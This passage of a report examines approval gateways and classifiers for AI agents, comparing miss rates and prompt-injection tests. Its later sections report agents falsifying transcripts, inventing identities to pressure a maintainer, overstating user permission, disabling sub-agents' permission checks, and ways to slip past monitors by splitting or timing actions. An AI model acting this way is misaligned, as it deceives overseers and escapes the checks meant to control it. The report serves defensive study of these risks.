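Weng tested the prototype mediator on two public catalogues written by other people. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files, and provided 1,330 commands. The other, tldr-pages, gives examples of normal use and provided 28,798 commands for 6,503 tools.

| What the mediator did | Misuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
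| Named a specific danger | 30.5% | about 9% |
| Marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let it run without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

One list of trusted tools largely determines both the missed misuses and the unnecessary prompts. Commands that use a tool on the list run without a prompt unless the software detects a danger. The software marks commands that use any other tool as uninspectable by default, and it flagged 83.4% of the normal commands for this reason alone. All 133 misuses that ran without a prompt used a trusted tool. Most wrote to temporary folders, and 21 used hidden abilities of otherwise harmless programs, such as text editors that can start other programs.

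Changing the list therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better analysis can improve this trade-off. For instance, Weng reduced silent misuses from 15.0% to 10.0%, mainly by making the software detect writes outside the project and more ways of reading passwords.

The table also suggests that the word "uninspectable" would do little to help an approver spot misuses, since it appeared more often on normal commands. Warnings about a specific danger were more informative, appearing about three times as often on misuses as on normal commands.

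Neither catalogue reflects how often people run each command. A developer who mostly uses a few dozen familiar tools could put them on the list and see far fewer prompts than the 87% suggests. The 10% isn't the chance that a real attack would succeed, because an attacker could choose a method the software misses. Weng also wrote 22 deceptive commands for the study, and none passed silently, but Weng considers the outside catalogue more reliable. An earlier version of the prototype had scored perfectly on its own tests while missing common misuses.

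Running a command in isolation can also show what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, which runs a command in a sandbox and gives a model a short report of its effects. In one case, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a compiled tool. Claude Code's automatic approver allowed the command, but the tool also overwrote a source file. CAPER's report showed the change, so its approver blocked the command, and the agent then copied the files itself.

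CAPER took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as its approver took without the report. This approach suits changes to local files and databases, but it is harder to apply to a payment or an email because the sandbox can't test the real action by carrying it out.

### Simulated people and forged narration

Kodathala and colleagues compared several versions of their approval gateway, most of which lacked one or more protections. One test used 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks and planted malicious instructions. The simulated agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to carry out the user's task. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

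| How the simulated approver decided | Narration only | Trusted card with narration | Trusted card alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared what it saw with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believed any narration it saw | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The approver that compared the card with the task was close to ideal. It checked the whole card against the one the gateway would have produced for the expected action, so it couldn't misread anything. Kodathala and colleagues call this check circular and treat the result as an upper limit on what people could achieve. The remaining 3% were all actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

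They also simulated a more fallible approver, which overlooked some differences. For example, they assumed it would miss a change before the @ sign in an email address 20% of the time. In a separate set of scripted attacks, forged narration always fooled this approver when it saw only the narration, and fooled it 10% of the time when it saw the card. The 10% depends on the assumed error rates, which don't come from observations of people.

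Showing an accurate card beside the narration did not help an approver that believed the narration. Removing the narration reduced successful attacks from 54% to 5% and did not make the careful approver perform worse. This is a good argument for leaving the narration out, although the simulation couldn't test whether people would find the card harder to understand without it.

When the prompt showed only the payee and amount, as some payment systems do, the fallible approver let through 20% of the AgentDojo attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The agent's narration was honest in this test, but the shorter prompt left out an email's subject, text and extra recipients.

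Binding each approval to a particular action had the clearest effect. Without binding, attacks succeeded every time when they changed an action after approval, reused an approval, extended a permission to a new recipient or redirected a file link. None succeeded against the full design. These results follow almost directly from the design, since the gateway runs only the action it stored.

### The second device and repeated requests

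Moving the card to a phone added no measurable protection. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result as one on a phone in 137 of 140 scripted-attack comparisons and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three exceptions came from an "allow similar" button that only the phone version had.

But none of the experiments let the attacker alter the computer's display, so they didn't test the situation in which a phone could help. The result therefore doesn't weaken the case for a separate device when the computer may be compromised. A trusted card on the same computer may be enough for a user worried only about a misleading agent.

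The "allow similar" button protected some simulated approvers but made others more vulnerable. In the test with a new recipient, it reduced the attack success rate from 20% to zero for the fallible approver, because the saved permission didn't cover the new address. For a careless approver, who sometimes clicked yes without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one click could authorize several later actions.

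An agent that kept asking for harmful actions eventually succeeded every time if the gateway had no limits on requests. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of sessions. A simple calculation shows why limits help only so much. If an approver wrongly accepts each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one mistake in $k$ requests is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

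With $p = 0.2$, the chance of at least one approval is almost 100% after 30 requests. If the gateway blocks the agent after three refusals, the chance is still 49%. A limit can reduce the number of attempts, but the approver also has to become more reliable.

### A browser test with no successful attacks

Irshad and colleagues tested their card in a working browser. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time without an approval step and 72% of the time with a dialog that repeated the web page's own button label. No attacks succeeded with the card, and agents still completed 78% of legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without an approval step.

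The test had 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks. In one attack, the page changed the payment's recipient after approval, and the browser's final check detected the change. Irshad and colleagues recorded what each page submitted, so an agent's mistaken claim of success didn't affect the score.

A short rule stood in for the human approver. With the card, the rule refused every action the software marked as elevated risk and approved the rest. The zero result therefore means that the software flagged each harmful action that reached the approver or stopped it afterwards. It doesn't show that a person would understand or obey the warning.

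The dialog's 72% also depends on how the test simulated the person approving actions. The simulated person refused only if the visible description contained one of five alarming words, such as "delete" or "transfer", that did not appear in the user's task. It therefore always approved a harmful button with a harmless label. Real people might sometimes be suspicious for other reasons, or approve an action despite an alarming label.

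The card also never blocked a legitimate task, but the scenarios made such errors less likely because the legitimate pages either had no outside recipient or used details the user had supplied. With an ordinary request such as "pay this invoice", the agent might have to find the payee's name and the amount itself, which could trigger a false warning.

One of the five models in the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is proprietary, although Irshad and colleagues describe all five as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Two models accounted for 248 of the 293 trials, and one had only seven. A separate test with GPT-4.1 also had no successful attacks with the card. This consistency is encouraging but not surprising, because the rules that flag an action don't depend on which model generated it.

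If the 293 trials were spread evenly over the four versions of the approval step, about 40 were attacks against the full card. Zero successes in 40 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Attacks that the scenarios didn't include could succeed more often.

The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, give a better idea of what people might do. Even with the most informative prompt, they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, so better information helped them much less than it helped the simulated approvers.

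### Language models as approvers

Language models read the cards more reliably than those volunteers did, although the tests differed. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. Each model saw the user's original instruction with the agent's narration, the trusted card, or both. The researchers told each model to approve only what the user had asked for.

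The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they had only the narration and 98% when they had a trusted card. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the narration and from 90% to 100% with the card. In the blind-copy example from the first section, all 15 models approved the request with the narration and refused it with the card.

Much of this improvement was unavoidable because the narration often left out the problem. The models caught every hidden recipient, forged description and action concealed by padding when judging from the card, but none when judging from the narration. Even with the card, they refused only 88% of visible but plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

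Unlike the simulated approver that believed the narration, the models were hardly affected by it when they also had the card. Removing the narration changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The requests were short and isolated, so the result may not extend to long sessions, where an agent has more chances to argue its case.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, compared with none when shown the narration alone. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real documents, Kodathala and colleagues had replaced the message text with labels such as "report placeholder", and the models reasonably objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the false denial rate is about 2%. The flaw doesn't explain the models' success with harmful requests, because they would still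 have refused 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

Harmful requests made up about two thirds of this test, but a real approver would see a far smaller share. Even a 2% false denial rate could then produce many more false denials than correct ones.

### Why a model may notice a letter that a person can't see

The models caught 96% of look-alike web and email addresses from the narration alone because, according to Kodathala and colleagues, the narration repeated the suspicious address. A person reading the same narration could have missed it.

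This is probably because a model receives text as tokens, which are numbered pieces of words or characters, rather than as letter shapes. A Latin a and a Cyrillic а normally produce different tokens even when a font draws them identically. A familiar name with one foreign letter may also break into an unusual sequence of tokens. The user's instruction contained the correct address, so the models could compare the two addresses.

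Kodathala and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the 96% comes from only three requests, repeated across models. One request used the digit 1 in place of the letter l, a difference people can see in many fonts.

A model would lose this advantage if it received a screenshot instead of text, because it would have to rely on the letters' shapes too. It would also lose it if software replaced the unusual letter before the model read the address, or if the narration gave the correct address while the call contained the imitation. An automated approver should therefore receive the call's original characters, along with a warning from a skeleton comparison. The warning would also help a person, who can't see the difference even by looking closely.

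### Why Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations

The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of those calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to allow a harmful action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Tool results could mislead the classifier through prompt injection.

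Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages are therefore necessary to judge permission, even though they make the classifier slightly more lenient.

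Withholding tool results from the classifier also removes useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against prompt injection. If trusted software looked up the job's owner, a card could show that fact without repeating the agent's description.

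Willison worries more about prompt injection than about an agent causing damage by accident. Anthropic reported a test by the evaluation company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using Codex's automatic reviewer, succeeded 5.83% of the time. Codex's reviewer reads the agent's messages, while Anthropic withholds them from its classifier, which might explain the difference.

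Without an approver, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference in attack success between Claude Code and Codex therefore came from the agents rather than their approvers. Codex's reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, while Claude Code's classifier had almost none to stop.

### Why measured miss rates range from 6% to 81%

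Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then repeated the test with additional attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

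An independent test found much higher rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and examined 253 actions that would change something. One request, for example, was to cancel an old computing job when similar jobs belonged to other people. They counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything outside the user's authority.

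| Test | Dangerous or unsafe actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's generated data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | Not reported | 7% |
| Apollo's attacks, before improvements | Not reported | 12% |
| Anthropic's real cases of agents exceeding their authority | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

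Apollo's attacks were malicious by design, and the classifier could often recognise them from the action itself. Sending a secret file to an unknown website is suspicious whoever asks for it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the user often did want a job cancelled, and the action was wrong only because it targeted the wrong job. The classifier couldn't see the tool results that might have shown whether it was the right one.

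Anthropic found the same weakness in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorize overwriting the project's history.

Those 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. Because the sample is small, its 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%, even for similar cases.

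Ji and colleagues also counted actions that never reached the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because users can normally review and reverse those edits. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of the 93 were unsafe. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often instead edited a project file that represented the jobs or stored data.

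This is a serious gap where project files control live systems, but in many projects removing an entry from a local file wouldn't delete anything elsewhere. Cleaning up stored files, one of the four kinds of task, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, largely because of such edits. Without that task, the overall miss rate would be about 64%, still far above Anthropic's figures.

Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version, before Anthropic announced the improvements from Apollo's test in August. The newer version may do better, but the added information about code repositories wouldn't necessarily reveal who owns a computing job. Ji and colleagues also used one model on artificial tasks and had another model label the actions. A person agreed with 44 of 50 labels, and changing all six disputed ones would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

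Apollo also says its figures shouldn't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%. Apollo's test measures resistance to fairly recognisable attacks, while Anthropic's measures judgment about actions at the edge of what the user allowed. Neither gives the miss rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often each kind of action occurs.

### Missing harm or interrupting work

A stricter approver misses less harm but blocks more legitimate work. Claude Code's classifier uses a fast filter to check each action that needs review, then a slower check to reconsider those the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check raised the miss rate to 17% but reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%.

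If 10 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would miss about one of them and block 849 harmless actions. Both stages together would miss about two and block 40 harmless actions. Whether one extra miss is worth 809 fewer interruptions depends on how much harm the missed action could do. Anthropic therefore still recommends careful human review for important changes to live systems.

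False alarms are less disruptive when the approver is a program. When Claude Code blocks an action, it normally sends the agent the reason, and the agent tries another way. Claude Code prompts the user to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With a human approver, every unnecessary prompt takes someone's attention.

In the test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier was stricter when a task involved live or shared systems. It missed 74.7% of unsafe actions in those tasks, compared with 88.1% in lower-risk settings, but it also blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2%. Being stricter helped only a little because the classifier still couldn't reliably identify which targets the user had authorized.

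Kodathala and colleagues simulated the same choice of which actions need approval, for people who become less careful with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway required no approvals, 35% when it required approval for everything, and 31% when it required approval only for payment amounts and new payees. Most of the successes in that last case were actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking changed when the researchers assumed a different rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't identify the best policy. Choosing one would require measuring how quickly real approvers tire and how much damage the actions that skip approval can do.

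## Would a capable agent mislead its approver on purpose?

Capable agents have deceived people and automated checks on purpose, usually to finish a difficult task. But in the best-documented cases from 2026, no agent disguised an action in an approval prompt without being instructed to or attacked. The card tests in the previous section don't show whether an agent would do this on its own, because the researchers scripted the false narration.

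### Four causes of a misleading prompt

An approval prompt can be misleading because of an interface fault, an honest mistake by the agent, prompt injection, or the agent's own intent to deceive. In the last case, the agent describes the action falsely because the false description is more likely to win approval. The approver may see the same prompt whatever the cause, so investigators need other evidence to identify it.

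| Cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface fault | The window cuts off an email's second recipient | A simple test program that makes the same call produces the same prompt |
| Honest mistake | The agent uses an old address and calls it the manager's | The agent's reasoning contains the same error, and the agent corrects it when it gets the right address |
| Prompt injection | A web page tells the agent to copy in a stranger | The behaviour stops when investigators remove the planted text |
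| The agent's own aim | The agent leaves out a recipient to avoid a refusal | The agent's reasoning contains the true description, and the false one appears mainly when someone is checking |

An agent may know the truth without intending to mislead its approver. In Wiz's tests of coding assistants, Claude Code identified the link's real target in its reasoning, but the surrounding software printed the misleading path. To show that an agent misled someone on purpose, investigators also need evidence that it chose the wording and did so to influence the approver. They can look for this by replaying a session many times and changing one thing at a time, such as the planted text or whether anyone reviews the action.

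An agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its aim, but it is becoming less dependable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model can control what its reasoning contains more reliably than almost any earlier Claude model. OpenAI still relies on monitoring reasoning, but its system card for GPT-6 Astra stresses the need for other ways to examine a model's behaviour.

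An agent can also overstep its limits without deceiving anyone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and on what it did to hide this. An agent that deletes a shared folder and promptly reports it would score low on concealment, however much damage it did.

### How Anthropic divides the causes

In March 2026, Anthropic gave four reasons why Claude Code might take a dangerous action: honest mistakes, prompt injection, overeager behaviour and a misaligned model. An overeager agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, while a misaligned model typically pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it didn't currently see misaligned models in practice. Interface faults aren't on the list because it covers the causes of agents' actions rather than what prompts show.

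Anthropic's internal log contains several overeager actions that required no false statement. Agents deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

But an overeager agent could also lie to its approver to get an action past a check while still working towards the user's goal. Anthropic's remark about misaligned models therefore doesn't rule out deliberate deception. In the most serious incidents of the following summer, agents deceived others to complete an assigned task.

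### Ability and opportunity

Whether an agent would mislead its approver depends on its ability, inclination and opportunity. Leaving a recipient out of a sentence takes almost no ability, but keeping a false account consistent through a long task is harder when a monitor reads every step. Anthropic tests this by measuring whether models can complete covert side tasks without detection. It found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested, and the best in some evaluations. The company treats this result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The tests don't show that the model would behave this way in ordinary work.

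An agent's opportunity to mislead its approver depends mostly on the software around the model. The agent can mislead with words only if the software shows its words to the approver. Anthropic withholds both the agent's messages and the descriptions attached to its tool calls from Claude Code's classifier.

The agent's words can still reach a classifier indirectly. When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Everything the first agent asked for would then look authorised to a classifier watching only the second. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction at handover, when it is still recognisable as the first agent's choice, and block it if necessary. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first, but by then it can only add a warning.

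### How often agents have deceived someone

Several accounts from 2026 give evidence about whether agents are inclined to mislead their approvers. The article *Claude Mythos Preview* summarises the system card that Anthropic published in April for the model of the same name. Anthropic's September system card covers Mythos 5.1. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines agents that OpenAI was testing in July. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests that the institute ran in the same month.

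| Account | Setting | What agents did | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claude Mythos Preview* | Anthropic's internal testing | Took actions they recognised as forbidden, then tried to conceal them | Fewer than 0.001% of interactions |
| Anthropic, on Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's internal use | Worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses |
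| METR | A hacking benchmark with some impossible tasks | Falsified the record of a tool call or its output | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts |
| AISI | A hacking challenge with open internet access | Acted against real people or organisations without permission, in some cases by deceiving them | 10 of 122 runs |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the low ones are rates per response in everyday work and the high ones are rates per run under unusual pressure. Even at one case in 10,000 responses, a company whose agents produce a million responses a day would have 100 cases daily.

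#### False records in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the benchmark graded its tasks.

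The agents had quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. Judging by their reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they developed ways to falsify their transcripts. The most advanced method recorded one command in the transcript while running a different one.

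METR found only small trials of this technique, not a complete faked solution. It studied only agents that had used the message board, so the 7% of transcripts with false entries isn't a rate for all of OpenAI's agents. But METR may have missed some cases, since better falsification is harder to detect. It also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and notes that it would have struggled to tell if that model's analysis was misleading.

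The agents always said they falsified transcripts to fool the scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. One agent submitted a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. This resembles a disguised approval prompt, because a project's owners decide whether to accept a change. But the agent had marked the change as a draft that nobody should accept, so the label seems to have been meant to avoid attention rather than to win approval.

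#### Fake identities in AISI's tests

In AISI's case, which involved a real human approver, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

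Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so its behavior is strong evidence that an agent can set out to mislead a person whose approval it needs. But the maintainer was a stranger reviewing a public contribution, not a user answering the agent's approval prompts. The agent also controlled nearly everything the maintainer could see, including the accounts used to vouch for the code, whereas a good approval prompt comes from software the agent can't influence.

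The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed open internet access. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI's counts imply that 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol included unauthorised actions, but most of those actions were part of one sustained effort. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

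Most of what is known about the incident comes from AISI itself. The institute declined interview requests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but it plans to have METR conduct an independent review.

#### Overstated permission in everyday work

Anthropic's findings are less dramatic but closer to ordinary approvals. Mythos 5.1 overstated what a user had authorised, which is the very thing an approver has to judge. It misrepresented the user's permission rather than the action, so a classifier could know exactly which file the agent wanted to delete and still wrongly believe that the user had asked for the deletion.

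Anthropic concluded that the model did this to complete users' tasks, not to pursue an independent goal, and its monitoring found no long-term deception. It had reached a similar view of Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic was "fairly confident" the incidents were attempts to solve users' tasks by unwanted means. Anthropic had not seen the same deception attempts in the model's final version.

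None of these incidents involved an agent disguising an action in an approval prompt, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. The agents that METR and AISI studied worked autonomously, so there was little chance of observing a disguised prompt. Anthropic's monitoring covers more ordinary work, but its counts include only the cases it detects.

### Does training reward whatever gets approved?

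The best argument for expecting deliberate deception is based on how companies train agents. In one common method, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If a task can succeed only after a reviewer approves an action, training rewards descriptions that get approved, whether or not they are true.

Suppose a reviewer accepts an honest description with probability $p_h$ and a misleading one with probability $p_m$. Finishing the task earns a reward $R$, while a misleading description leads to a penalty $C$ with probability $d$, the chance that the training process detects it. On average, training then favours the misleading description if

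$$(p_m - p_h)R > dC$$

For example, suppose the reviewer accepts 60% of honest descriptions and 90% of misleading ones, and the penalty for being caught is twice the reward for approval. Misleading the reviewer then earns the agent more on average than honesty whenever the chance of detection is below 15%.

By the same formula, a careless approver gives an agent little reason to lie, because $p_h$ is already high. An agent has more to gain from deceiving a stricter approver, such as Claude Code's classifier, which blocked far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment than the human testers did. This is a good reason not to show a strict approver the agent's own words.

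Some evidence suggests that training can produce unwanted habits in this way. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login details, and the habit spread to other tasks. In OpenAI's tests, the agents went to great lengths to falsify the actions in their transcripts but did not try to falsify their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR suggests that training may have taught them to ignore the chance that scorers would read their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. METR also thinks they may have picked this up from the benchmark's published description.

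Neither example involved an approval prompt, and the argument applies only if training includes a reviewer, a scorer or something similar. Companies can find and remove accidental rewards, as Anthropic did with the tasks that rewarded guessing. Mythos 5.1's rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model.

### Do haste, error and injection explain more?

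The opposing argument is that most recorded failures don't require intent to deceive. An agent takes a shortcut, mistakes a shared file for its own, or follows instructions planted in a web page. The misleading approval prompts that security companies demonstrated in coding assistants came from injected text or from the way the software displayed paths.

Newer models are more capable and, in several respects, better behaved, which suggests that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model more inclined to misbehave. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the failure rate in an Anthropic test of destructive actions on live systems fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in realistic tests, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls.

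The trend is uneven. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task, but slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass human approval.

Agents also sometimes ask honestly and accept a refusal, even during serious misconduct. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset. It described the plan on the message board and asked the other agents for consent. One of them objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. This is only one case, and the approver was another agent, but it shows that an agent willing to break rules won't necessarily disguise every request.

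Haste and error are good explanations for the incidents in Anthropic's log, but they can't explain invented identities or a transcript that records a command the agent never ran. Those agents weren't confused about the facts, and METR found that agents often recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were attacking too.

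Agents have therefore been shown to deceive deliberately in pursuit of an assigned task, at least under pressure. The cases don't show how often this would happen in everyday approval prompts, where the task is usually possible and the approver usually says yes.

### What trusted rendering leaves to the agent

A designer could reply that the agent's motives hardly matter if the prompt never relies on the agent's words. Under trusted rendering, no lie, mistake or injected sentence can change the displayed recipient. Anthropic similarly says its classifier should block a dangerous action whatever caused it. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, removing the agent's narration protected even an approver that would have believed it.

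This is a strong reply to false narration, but it assumes that the agent can't alter the software that displays and runs the call. Agents in OpenAI's tests replaced part of the system that executed their commands, so an approver could have seen an accurate copy of the request while something else ran. The agents' preparations appeared in their transcripts, so a reviewer who checked those earlier steps carefully might have stopped them. A gateway on a separate machine, as in the Agent Step-Up design, would be harder to replace.

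The agent also writes some of the text inside a tool call. The malicious change to the Hugging Face project had a title and a description, both of which were arguments of the request, so a trusted card would have copied them, including the false claim about diagnostics. The card can put such text in quotation marks, but the approver has to examine the code to learn what the change does. File names and script comments raise the same problem.

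#### Which action to request

The agent usually chooses among several ways to do a task, and some may be much easier than others to understand from an accurate prompt. An agent that sends an email with an uninspectable script instead of `send_email` may have an innocent reason, such as convenience, but the approver is just as unsure what the script will do as if the agent meant to mislead them.

An accurate prompt also can't reveal why the agent wants the action. If the agent asks to read a file of customer addresses, the prompt can show the file's name and location, but not whether the agent needs the addresses for the user's task or for something it plans to do later.

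#### How to divide the work

An agent can carry out a task in many small steps, each of which looks acceptable. Let $h$ measure the harm an approver can see in an action or a group of actions, and let $\tau$ be the level at which the approver refuses. A series of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ can pass every individual check even though the approver would have refused the whole:

$$h(a_i) < \tau \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad h(a_1, \dots, a_n) > \tau$$

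In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the request to send a file to an approved auditor was an example of this. Binding doesn't help, because each action runs exactly as approved.

Anthropic addresses part of the problem by instructing Claude Code's classifier to treat a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the file. This works only for steps the classifier can see and connect. OpenAI's agents divided their projects among hundreds of participants, and a reviewer who followed only one participant would have missed most of the plan.

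#### When to ask, and whether to ask at all

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so the timing of a request can affect whether it is approved. An agent can benefit from this without planning to, because risky steps such as publishing a finished program tend to come at the end of a task. Trusted rendering makes the late prompt accurate but doesn't restore the approver's attention.

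The agent also decides what to do after a refusal. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction not to work around the block. After the public challenge to its code, AISI's agent considered continuing under a new identity. Approval software can limit repeated requests only if it recognises that they share a source and purpose.

An approval prompt also doesn't help if the agent finds a way to act without triggering one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, in very rare cases, launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. Ji and colleagues found a more ordinary version in Claude Code, where agents edited project files that didn't need the classifier's approval.

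Intent matters most when an agent can choose among routes like these. Suppose a set of checks catches 95% of dangerous actions in a test. If an agent's mistakes are unrelated to the checks' weaknesses, about 5% of similar mistakes will get through. But an agent trying to avoid refusal may concentrate on the actions the checks miss, and far more than 5% of its attempts could succeed. A miss rate measured on accidents is therefore a poor guide to how well the same checks would stop an agent that was trying to get past them.
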